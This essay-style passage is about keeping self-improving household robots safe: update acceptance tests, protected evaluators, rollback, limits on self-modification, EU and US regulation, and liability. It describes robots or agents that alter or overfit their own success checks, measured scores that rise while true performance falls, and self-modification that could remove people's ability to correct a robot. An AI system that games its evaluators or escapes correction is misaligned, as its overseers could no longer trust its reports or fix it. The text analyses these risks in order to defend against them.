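An average score can hide the loss of a skill that the robot rarely needs, such as stopping for a child. *SAGE* (2026) describes a remedy for software agents that compares the old and new versions case by case and penalises a newly failed case more heavily than it rewards a newly solved one. This works only if the cases test that skill. *Masked Erosion* (2026) warns that self-improving agents can lose redundant safeguards despite an acceptance test. Suppose the cup robot has both a force limit and a rule to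 slow down near people. Losing the rule might not affect any test result as long as the force limit still prevents injuries, but the robot would have no backup if the force limit failed.

The burden of proof should also be different for safety skills. The robot can keep its old grasp if a test doesn't show whether a new one is better, but uncertainty about whether an update has made it worse at stopping is a reason to reject the update. Five successful stops in a row are weak evidence that the robot stops reliably. It takes about 300 stops without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

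A maker could run tests like these on identical robots, but a household could not. The maker could use a padded dummy arm, since nobody should run these tests with a real child. Testing this way would be practical for an occasional large update but not for every small correction, which is another reason to keep the code and weights behind safety skills separate from those the robot changes often.

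### Keeping the judge out of reach

A robot that can change its own tests can make any grasp pass. This can happen without deliberate cheating, as SEAR's faulty success check showed. Zhou and colleagues therefore use two separate checks. The robot uses an internal verifier, which it may improve, to decide which everyday changes to keep. The researchers use a *protected evaluator*, a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the robot can't read, train on or alter, to test any change to the verifier and measure whether the updated robot has actually improved.

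The cup robot's protected evaluator might be a rack of glasses at the maker's laboratory, with force sensors and cameras that the robot does not control. The record of each test also has to include any help from people, such as catching a slipping glass.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *RLE-Bench* how much difference hidden tests can make. They had coding agents train robot policies in simulation. An evaluation service scored each attempt during development, and a separate program, whose workings the agents could not see, gave the final score. When the agents could rehearse the final tasks, their last development score was within 5 points of the final score. When the final program disturbed the tasks in ways the agents had never seen, success was 19 points below the development score on one set of tasks and 41 points below on another. Several agents anticipated disturbances and practised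 on ones they had invented, but none eliminated the gap.

A robot that tests its new grasp only in its own kitchen, with its own glasses, is in much the same position as those agents. That may be acceptable if the robot will never work anywhere else, but even that kitchen will change.

A hidden test becomes less secret the more the robot uses it. If the robot submits a hundred grasps and learns each time whether it passed, it can gradually work out what the test rewards without ever seeing the test. Zhou and colleagues recommend limiting how much feedback the robot gets and saving some unused tests for the final judgement.

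### Proposing, accepting and releasing

The robot's learning procedure can propose any number of grasps, since a proposal alone changes nothing. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two later decisions. *Acceptance* determines whether future versions of the robot will build on the change. *Release* permits the robot to use the change physically, under stated conditions and safeguards.

Acceptance and release can come in either order. Simulation can't show whether a wet glass will slip, so the robot needs real trials before anyone can accept the grasp, and those trials need a limited release. The maker might allow the grasp on empty plastic tumblers when nobody is within reach. If the trials go well, the maker could accept the grasp and extend the release to glasses, but still not to hot drinks.

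Separating the decision to keep a change from the decision to release it also means that a dangerous change can't be released just because it scored well. A grasp may be worth storing as a starting point for further practice long before it is safe to use near people. The release decision should cover the policy, camera software, emergency controller and hardware together, because a new grasp can put the arm in positions that the emergency controller has never handled.

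### How many glasses are enough?

The acceptance test itself can be simple. Try both grasps on n glasses each and measure the success rates p_old and p_new. Then calculate the lowest gain that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

lower bound = (p_new − p_old) − 1.645 × √( p_new(1 − p_new)/n + p_old(1 − p_old)/n )

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one experiment to the next. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the measured difference gives a one-sided 95% lower bound. The robot keeps the new grasp only if this bound is above zero.

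Suppose success rises from 80% to 88%.

| Glasses per grasp | Measured gain | Allowance for chance | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | 8.5 points | −0.5 points | Reject |
| 200 | 8 points | 6.0 points | +2.0 points | Keep |

The best estimate of the new grasp's gain is 8 points in both rows, but with 100 glasses, a gain that size could too easily be luck. Even if the true gain were exactly 8 points, the grasp would pass the smaller test less than half the time and the larger one about 70% of the time. At thirty glasses a day, the larger test would take almost two weeks.

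A useless change has about a 5% chance of passing, so a robot that tests 20 of them has a 64% chance of keeping at least one.

Choosing the best of several candidates creates a bigger problem, because luck inflates the winner's score. Suppose the robot tries ten new grasps on 50 glasses each, and every grasp has a true success rate of 80%. The best will typically score about 88%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out that picking a winner before the test, or reusing the same test cases in later rounds, invalidates the usual guarantee. One solution is to choose the best grasp using half of the glasses and then compare it with the old grasp on the other half.

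The test also doesn't show whether the new grasp is good enough. Dropping 12% of wet glasses is better than dropping 20%, but a family with good crystal might reasonably find both rates unacceptable, so a minimum standard has to be a separate condition.

### Champions and challengers

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, tested a simpler rule. One coding agent controlled a simulated arm, and a second repeatedly revised the first agent's prompts, tools and control rules. Each revision (the challenger) replaced the current version (the champion) only if it succeeded more often on the same fixed set of cases.

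When each decision was based on 100 trials, success on new tasks rose from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds. By the formula above, the lower bound on that gain is about 5 points. When the researchers accepted every revision instead, success on the training tasks rose from 42% to 47%, then fell to 34% by the eighth round. Each bad revision became the basis for the next one. Under the champion–challenger rule, 22 of the 30 challengers proposed by the second agent failed to beat the champion.

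Small tests were much less useful:

| Trials per decision | Final success on training cases | Final success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 67% |

With ten trials, the final champion had the best training score but did only slightly better than the original version on new tasks, and with five trials it did worse. A home robot will often have only five or ten comparable attempts, so this result is discouraging for robots that judge their own changes from a few days of chores.

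Because the rule does not require a clear win, a revision that makes no difference would replace the champion by luck almost half the time, unless ties are common. The rule probably worked here because the tests were fairly large and many of the bad revisions were clearly bad. Wei and colleagues ran only one series of 30 rounds at each size, so another series might have ended differently.

### Testing an update on the job

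*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, which tests new policies while the robot does its normal work. A language model decides when the robot has collected enough useful attempts to justify retraining. For a limited number of trials, the robot then tries the new policy before any other on the skills it was meant to improve. If the new policy fails, the robot falls back on the old policy or a scripted movement.

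The fallback could make a bad policy look good, because the robot may still finish the task. Robo-COP therefore also judges individual skills. A new policy must actually improve the skills it was trained for, and it must satisfy two further conditions:

- overall success ≥ recent success with the old policy − δ_task
- completion rate of each earlier skill ≥ its rate with the old policy − δ_skill

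The second condition covers skills the robot gained in earlier updates, if it has enough evidence about them. The tolerances δ_task and δ_skill keep a good policy from being rejected because of one unlucky trial. In principle, small losses within these tolerances could add up over many updates.

On ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP reached 73.8% success in new trials, compared with 64.8% for the same system without retraining and 65.8% for a version that retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every result. Robo-COP rejected 5 of its 12 candidate policies. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the tests, because Robo-COP also chose when to train. On the three tasks that the original policy could already do by itself, Robo-COP reached 80.0%, while the version that never retrained reached 89.3%.

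There were also three tasks on a real arm, each with 20 final trials.

| Real task | What Robo-COP did | Success without retraining | Success with Robo-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup and a roll of tape | Trained a policy, then rejected it | 40% | 40% |
| Emptying a lidded pot | Trained a policy and adopted it | 35% | 70% |
| Putting away mustard and carrots | Decided not to train | 40% | 40% |

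The average success rate rose from 38.3% to 50.0%, entirely because of the pot task. When the researchers forced an update on the mustard task without the test, success fell to 20%. The test seems to have protected the robot from bad updates with little downside, though three tasks are too few to show how often it would do so.

Robo-COP's rule is the closest of these to a monotonicity check, but it protects skills such as picking up a block, and none of its conditions would detect that the robot had stopped making way for people.

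### A test can be too strict

Rejecting an update also has a drawback, because the robot keeps dropping glasses that a better grasp would have saved. Luo and colleagues report a 2026 study by Ma and Wu that compared acceptance rules on an artificial pushing task. Under the most conservative rule, the robot accepted no updates and never improved. Under a less strict rule, which compared paired results, it accepted 31.6% of updates. It learned better when it adopted every update.

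This seems to contradict the results of Wei and Zhang, but a formula in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) helps to explain the difference. Suppose a share π of proposals would help, with an average gain of G, and the rest would do harm, with an average loss of L. A test accepts a share α of the good proposals and β of the bad ones. The robot improves on average if

π × α × G > (1 − π) × β × L

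Let G be 4 points and L be 3, and suppose a test accepts half of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones. The average change per proposal is then:

| Share of proposals that help | Adopt everything | Use the test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.9 points | +0.5 points |
| 80% | +2.6 points | +1.6 points |

A test is valuable when most proposed changes are bad, as they apparently were for Wei's agent, but mainly slows the robot down when most are good. A rule that rejects every change gives zero in both rows.

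The formula assumes that later gains can make up for a loss, as they can for a few more dropped glasses, so it would be wrong to use it for injuries. A robot could reasonably adopt new ways of stacking plastic cups with little testing, since a mistake would do almost no harm and the robot would soon have evidence to correct it. It would be reckless to adopt a change to how hard the robot pushes with so little testing, because a mistake there could injure someone.

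The formula also shows when a second test is worth having. If two tests make independent mistakes and each accepts 5% of bad changes, only 0.25% of bad changes will pass both. But if both rely on the same camera, which can't see hairline cracks, they may accept the same bad grasps, in which case the second adds nothing. A test that uses a force sensor would probably add more than a second test that uses the same images.

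### Proofs and fixed limits

Some changes can be proved safe instead of being tested in many trials. Zhou and colleagues describe 2019 work by Fulton and Platzer in which a system revises its models and control rules together with proofs that they are safe. During operation, the system discards any model that contradicts its observations.

For example, a mobile robot might have three models of its braking distance, for dry tiles, carpet and a wet floor. At first, it keeps enough distance to stop safely under all three. If it stops in a shorter distance than the wet-floor model predicts, it can discard that model and move closer to obstacles. The guarantee holds only if one of the remaining models is accurate. If someone has spilled cooking oil and none of the models describes an oily floor, the proof no longer guarantees that the robot will stop in time.

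This approach suits braking distances and speed limits, which physics describes fairly well. It would be much harder to apply to a grasp learned by a large neural network, and it does not cover arbitrary changes to a robot's learning procedure.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if programs can propose any change to themselves, no test that always finishes can both accept every improvement and reject every other change. This holds even if the test is randomised or hidden from the program. The paper also shows that a program's measured score can rise in every round while its true score falls. Real robots can avoid the general case by restricting what they may change, limiting how many changes they may propose and occasionally checking the results against the outside world.

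*RegenHarness* (2026) describes a design that puts the most important limits in lower layers that the robot can't rewrite. Force guards, collision guards and emergency stops work independently of the language model that plans the robot's tasks. The planner can add a restriction, such as moving more slowly around a sleeping dog, but it can't remove one that a lower layer imposes. If information needed for safety is missing, the robot doesn't carry out the action. The robot could still break a glass with a bad grasp, but it couldn't raise the hand's maximum force.

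### What restoring the old version leaves behind

If the new grasp turns out badly, reloading the old policy won't mend the broken glasses. Zhou and colleagues note that reloading can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction either. If the new grasp has worn a finger pad smooth, the old grasp may work less well than before.

Some harm can happen before anyone accepts the change. Luo and colleagues describe a robot that crushes an object while exploring, pushes it out of reach while resetting the scene, and then records the attempt as useful because its detector missed the damage. Rejecting the grasp afterwards would not undo any of this. The risk also adds up over repeated practice. If each round has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of hurting someone, the chance of at least one injury over 100 rounds could be as high as 10%, even if the robot rejects every change it tries.

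Software can also be hard to restore. When Robo-COP tests a bad policy, its memory fills up with advice not to use the learned policy for grasping. If it then restored only the old policy's weights, that advice would still make it less likely to use the old policy, which may grasp well. The system therefore marks such advice as unverified so that it can check the advice again.

The robot also has to undo changes that make it worse. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that coding agents in pilot runs kept building on their latest edit even after being told it had made the robot worse. The researchers added a rule that automatically starts the next session from the best version so far. The rule ignores small differences so that the system doesn't switch back and forth because of chance.

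A robot holding a full glass should put it down before switching back to an old policy, because it may otherwise be in a position that the old policy never learned to handle. If a humanoid is already falling, restoring earlier software won't prevent the impact. For that case, a system called SafeFall predicts unavoidable falls and moves the robot into a position that spreads the force. It protected a full-sized humanoid in falls at 3 metres per second, but it doesn't protect people the robot might land on.

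### Where people should spend their attention

People can't check every change. If 10,000 household robots each proposed one change a week and each review took ten minutes, the maker would need about 42 full-time reviewers. A family that gets a request every evening will probably start approving them without reading them.

It makes sense to spend most of this attention on the few changes that affect many later ones. A mistake in a grasp affects one kind of glass, but a mistake in the acceptance test can let through hundreds of bad grasps. The many repairs to the testing system in Wang's simulated kitchen also suggest that the tests need more attention than the skills. Changes to the protected evaluator should need a person's approval, as changes to safety limits and rewards do, even if the law doesn't require it.

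Investigating disagreements between tests is another good use of people's time. If a grasp does well in simulation but badly on real glasses, either the simulator or the measurement is wrong, and later tests that rely on it may be wrong too. A person could also inspect a few accepted changes at random each month to check whether the tests are missing problems.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing immediately after each update, since a good long-term average can hide failures that occur at that point. They also suggest repeating only the safety tests whose assumptions the update has affected. A new grasp, for example, would require repeating the tests of grip force and of handing things to people, but probably not those of stair climbing.

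Robots that ask for help when they are uncertain need less supervision. But a robot may be confident and wrong, or it may ask too late. If a glass of boiling water is already slipping, the owner won't have time to answer. People have to guard against such failures by setting limits beforehand, such as not letting the robot use a new grasp on hot drinks until the grasp has worked reliably on cold ones.

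## How much self-modification a service robot needs

Somebody has to test everything a robot can change about itself, so a maker must decide how much the robot should be able to change. The options range from a frozen robot to *full self-modification*, the ability to change every part of oneself, including the learning procedure, the acceptance test and the final goals. A *service robot* does useful tasks for people outside factory production, such as cleaning, fetching or care. It probably needs more freedom than a frozen robot has, but far less than full self-modification.

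### The argument from a limited purpose

A service robot gets its purpose from people. A robot bought to clear tables doesn't have to work out whether tables are worth clearing. Van Lier and colleagues describe open-ended learning, the highest level of control over goals that they consider for robots, as "remote from the applied requirements of robotics". Even Yamada, who wants machines that can revise their own values, considers this necessary only for human-like autonomy, which few people want from a service robot.

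Homes vary a great deal, but smaller changes can deal with most of the obvious differences.

| What changes in the home | What would deal with it |
|---|---|
| Someone knocks the robot's camera | A new calibration constant |
| The family wants mugs on the lower shelf | A stored preference |
| A new dishwasher has a different latch | A new skill |
| The family buys stemmed glasses | More practice at grasping |
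| A toddler starts to walk | Stricter limits, set by a person |

None of these changes requires a new final goal. The examples are illustrative, and the studies of robots in unfamiliar homes don't show how often each kind of change would have prevented a failure. But if most failures come from bad grasps and missing skills, letting the robot change its goals won't prevent them.

Each further power also takes away something that a tester could rely on. Luo and colleagues set out which safety assumptions a change can break:

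| What the robot may change | What a tester can no longer assume |
|---|---|
| Its policy | It still moves within the limits, and reacts within the times, that the safety system expects |
| Its world model | Contact in the model matches contact with real objects |
| Its skills, memory or way of resetting the scene | Each skill starts and ends in a safe position |
| Its reward or its judge of success | A high score means safe, useful work |
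| Its training code | The tests are separate from the training, and the robot can't reach what it shouldn't |

These changes can also interact. A new skill that is safe with the old policy may not be safe with the new one. If each of the five has an old and a new version, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

The argument is weaker for a robot with a broad purpose. "Help around the house" rules out very little of what a robot might learn, whereas "clear the table" rules out most of it. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a purpose limits where a robot works, but people still can't foresee everything it will learn there. They expect this to be harder for general-purpose robots, which several makers of humanoids hope to sell.

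### When a change pays for itself

A useful power can still cost more than it returns. A practice routine or a library of repairs takes robot time to build, and then it needs upkeep. Luo and colleagues propose a test for such investments. If the set-up costs C₀, and the i-th use saves s_i but requires m_i of upkeep, the investment pays off only if

Σ_i (s_i − m_i) > C₀

before a change in the task, the home or the robot makes it obsolete.

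Suppose a robot spends 40 hours building a practice routine for handling wet glasses. Each week the routine saves three robot-hours and needs one hour of upkeep, so the robot recovers the 40 hours by the end of week 20. If someone replaces the gripper at the end of week 12 and the routine is useless with the new one, the robot has recovered only 24 hours and loses the other 16.

A smaller repair might have been better. Suppose adjusting the existing grasp takes 4 hours and saves one hour a week after upkeep.

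| Net robot-hours gained | Practice routine | Small repair |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 weeks | −16 | +8 |
| After 36 weeks | +32 | +32 |
| After 52 weeks | +64 | +48 |

The routine is the better choice only if conditions stay much the same for more than 36 weeks. Luo and colleagues likewise conclude that resource-intensive retraining can make sense for a robot with a stable body and recurring tasks, but that a small, reversible repair is better when new hardware is on the way.

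When a robot gets a new gripper, it may need to change only some of its skills. A stored force threshold may be wrong for the new gripper, while the strategy of letting go, backing away and trying again still works. If the robot records what each skill depends on, it can recheck the skills that depend on the gripper and keep the rest.

The test has to count each resource separately, because a routine that saves the robot time may still not be worthwhile if the owner has to put the cups back every evening. Luo and colleagues also keep safety out of the calculation, treating it as a limit that no amount of saved time can justify crossing.

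If a maker builds the same routine once for 100 identical robots, each robot's share of the 40 hours is 24 minutes, and the routine saves that much time within the first week. This is a reason to do the time-consuming work at the company, as Unitree plans to, rather than separately in every kitchen, although any mistake in it then reaches every home. These figures are invented, and Luo and colleagues found no study that had estimated the real ones.

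### Why freezing a robot is not enough

The opposing case is that homes keep changing. Nguyen and colleagues expect humanoids to work for years after delivery, and they expect the robot's surroundings, its body, the knowledge it needs and the abilities required for long-term independence to change in that time. A policy that suited the home on the first day will gradually suit it less. They also think it is impractical for people to update by hand all the models a humanoid relies on, which include separate ones for walking, prediction, perception and planning.

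Feng and colleagues go further and propose something close to full self-modification, in which the robot would change which tasks it pursues, the design of its models and even the criteria by which it evaluates itself. They argue that this is necessary because designers cannot list in advance all the objects, goals and conditions that a robot will meet outside the laboratory.

For example, the owner of a robot that fetches things might break a hip and need help getting out of bed, a task the maker hadn't planned for. Or the maker might go out of business, leaving no one to send updates or approve changes.

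These are good reasons to let a robot change, but mostly in limited ways. A worn joint requires recalibration or repair, and an unfamiliar dishwasher requires a new skill. Outdated knowledge requires a newer model, which the maker can supply. Nguyen and colleagues include open-ended improvement in the fourth driver, which seems to support broader changes. But their other examples are learning skills, reflecting on experience and correcting mistakes, and a robot can do all of these without changing its purpose.

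Feng and colleagues consider self-chosen tasks harder to engineer than self-updating memory, and they list goal drift, unsafe tasks and the lack of stable rules for switching tasks among the main obstacles. They call changes to the model's own design the least mature part of their proposal, because too little theory exists to guarantee that such changes will be stable or safe.

The broken hip requires a change in the robot's job, but the robot doesn't have to make that decision. The owner can ask for the change, and the maker can check whether the robot's arms are strong enough to support a person before it learns the skill. A robot that decided alone might not discover that its arms were too weak until it was lifting the owner out of bed. If the maker has gone out of business, another company could take over the checks, as independent garages do for old cars. Until then, the robot could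 keep making small changes that its original tests still cover.

The acceptance test is the hardest part to keep unchanged for years, because the robot's mistakes become subtler as it improves and an old test may miss them. Even so, as with its reward, the robot only needs to be able to propose a new test, not install it.

### European rules for machines that change

EU law already provides for machines that modify themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for "self-evolving behaviour". It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU agency for safety at work, and it replaces a directive from 2006. Its requirements include the following:

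- Before sale, the maker assesses the hazards that it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.
- The machine's control system keeps it within its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- People can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
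- The machine collects evidence of any change to its software.
- Where relevant, the machine communicates what it is going to do, and why, in a form that its operators can understand.

These rules would let a robot learn a better grip for wet glasses, but not raise its own speed limit if this might hurt someone, or take on a job outside the task its maker had defined. A robot capable of full self-modification could rewrite its task and remove people's ability to correct it, so its maker probably couldn't show that it complied.

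The strictest checks apply when the part that learns also performs a safety function. According to a summary from the European Parliament, an outside body must assess safety components that have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. This would cover a person detector that keeps learning and triggers the robot's emergency stop, but grasping software would not need such an assessment just because it keeps learning.

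It is less clear whether the regulation covers household robots. It excludes domestic household appliances that come under EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, but it does not define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner probably fits the exclusion, but a two-armed humanoid that lifts pans, and that its maker also sells to hotels, may not. The rules that deal most directly with self-modification could therefore fail to cover some of the robots that work closest to children.

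### Changes approved in advance

A product that learns may also change so much that it needs a new assessment. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires one when a high-risk AI system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment.

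Only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply directly to robots that count as machinery, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a different part of the Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect certain AI Act rules, including those on risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 43 is not among those rules, so its exception for changes fixed in advance may not carry over.

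The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. An unplanned change counts only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and also requires certain physical or protective measures, such as new guards or extra stability. This definition suits a press with a bigger motor better than a robot whose new grasp squeezes too hard, because the robot needs a lower force limit rather than a guard.

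A home robot that counts as a radio-equipped appliance could still come under the full AI Act from August 2028 if its AI falls into the high-risk category. Robot models already on sale by then would stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The explanation of this rule in the EU's 2026 text does not mention products that change their own design, so it's unclear when a robot's retraining would end the exemption.

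The United States has a more developed system for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for a device with AI should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The plan can cover changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one device to another.

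A plan of this kind for a robot's grasp might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description | The robot may change where and how firmly it grips a cup, up to a fixed maximum force |
| Protocol | It compares each new grip with the old one on 200 glasses and keeps the new one only if it is clearly better |
| Effects | A bad grip could break a glass or spill a drink, so the robot uses new grips only on cold drinks at first |

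The plan can cover many grips that nobody has tried yet, because it limits the range of changes and keeps the test fixed. It could not cover a robot that can also rewrite the protocol in the second row, so full self-modification doesn't fit this model of approval.

The comparison with medicine is limited because hospitals have trained staff and must report serious injuries that a device may have caused. A family whose robot breaks a glass will probably not report it, so a plan for home robots would need another way to detect changes that have gone wrong.

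### What the safety standard takes for granted

The main international safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), focuses on three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. It describes the hazards of using them and sets requirements for removing the risks or reducing them "to an acceptable level".

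The second edition of ISO's *Robotics* has reached its final draft and will replace the 2014 text. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical applications, and considers physical contact between robots and people. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the service robot market has grown since the first edition.

Sorting robots into types assumes that a maker knows before sale what work a robot will do. A robot that learns a new grip for cups is still a mobile servant. If it taught itself to support its owner's weight after a hip operation, it would be working as a physical assistant, and nobody would have assessed it for the hazards of that work. A new skill can therefore take a robot outside its safety assessment even if its final goal, to help its owner, has stayed the same.

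### Who answers for a robot that has rewritten itself?

If a robot develops its own way of carrying a mug and scalds a guest, the maker might object that nobody at the company wrote that movement.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). An agent is accountable if it is the source of a morally good or bad action. It is responsible only if praising or blaming it also makes sense, which normally requires something like intentions. They argue that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, so people could repair, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it deserved punishment.

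In their view, whether something counts as an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer considers. The guest sees an arm that seems to act by itself and to learn, while an engineer who can inspect the update rule may see a program that is still following its instructions.

Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf (2008) reply from the engineer's point of view in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. They represent an agent's program as a table that determines what the agent does in each situation. If the agent can't modify the table, they hold the designer fully responsible for its behaviour. They conclude that the designer still has strong moral responsibility even if the agent can modify the whole table, which is close to full self-modification.

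That seems right, because the designer decided to let the table change. The opposite rule would also encourage makers to escape blame by giving their robots more power to rewrite themselves. The preamble to the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive similarly states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm.

A designer who cannot foresee what a robot will learn in a customer's home can still restrict what it may change, or decide not to sell it. That unpredictability is a reason to give the robot narrower powers, and a designer who ignores it may deserve blame for what the robot learns, even years later.

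Other people can share the responsibility. Van Lier and colleagues suggest holding owners accountable for using a robot outside its intended scope, and requiring a licence for some specialised robots, as some places do for exotic pets. When a robot malfunctions, a monitoring team could disable it and take it away, and insurance could compensate the victim. Owners who taught a robot to toss plates into the sink should bear some of the blame for the broken ones, but they should bear very little for harm caused by accepting an update that nobody could have understood.

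Working out who did what requires records. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, makers must be able to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year and a log of safety software versions for five. But these records are meant only to show compliance when a national authority asks, so the scalded guest might need another legal route to see them.

### Testing "acceptable misalignment" at home

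Even a careful maker can't remove every risk from a robot. Van Lier and colleagues argue that nobody can align a robot perfectly with human values, because people disagree about values and about who should choose them. Values also change, and engineers can't encode every exception. The researchers therefore propose deciding which failures people should be willing to live with, which they call *acceptable misalignment*. They compare a robot to a playground, where builders can't stop children from falling but can keep the falls short and the ground soft.

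The risk that remains after such precautions must first be *limited*. Van Lier and colleagues consider the likelihood and severity of harm, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be undone and whether small risks add up. Suppose a robot serves four hot drinks a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of scalding someone each time. The chance of a scald in one household is about 1 in 700 a year, but across 10,000 households about 15 people a year would be scalded. A broken tumbler is easy to accept by this standard, but rarity alone does not make a burn to a baby acceptable.

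The risk must also be justified to the people who bear it. Good sales are not enough to justify it, since buyers may lack information or alternatives. An owner who wants the table cleared faster can reasonably accept a few more broken glasses, but a visiting grandchild or a paid cleaner gets little of that benefit and probably had no say in accepting the risk. The robot could therefore practise a new grip in an empty kitchen, but practising while the cleaner is mopping beside it would be harder to justify.

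Finally, the assessment must remain open to revision. Hotter weather has made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, so equipment that was once safe needs to be reassessed. Similarly, a robot's grip that drops one cup in fifty may be fine until a baby in the home learns to crawl and is regularly on the floor below it.

Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in four stages:

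1. Developers make the robot reliable and remove misleading features, such as eyes that can't see.
2. A group of experts decides whether the robot suits a particular role and setting, and on what conditions.
3. The robot works in an organisation, such as a hospital or museum, where several people supervise what it learns and phase out unwanted behaviour.
4. The robot enters private homes, but it can learn only within an "authorized envelope" of behaviour that the third stage has shown to be acceptable.

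The cup robot could spend the third stage in a hotel breakfast room, where it would handle far more cups than in a home, the staff could stop it, and the hotel could replace what it broke. This should work well for learning grips, but less well for learning how to behave at home around a toddler or a grandparent who gets up at night, when nobody is supervising the robot. The envelope would need extra limits for homes, beyond those used in the hotel.

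The proposal also doesn't set thresholds. It gives good reasons to worry about 15 scalds a year but doesn't settle whether five would be acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues point out a similar gap in the AI Act, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't fully specify how to judge that. They also leave open who would supervise the four stages and which laws would enforce them.

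Their comparison with animals helps show how much self-modification the scheme could tolerate. Nobody can predict exactly what a dog will do, but people can live with dogs because they know roughly what a dog's body, experience and surroundings make possible. A robot that learns new grips below a fixed maximum force is unpredictable in this limited way. A robot that could change any part of itself would be much harder to predict, and it could also rewrite the envelope meant to contain its learning.
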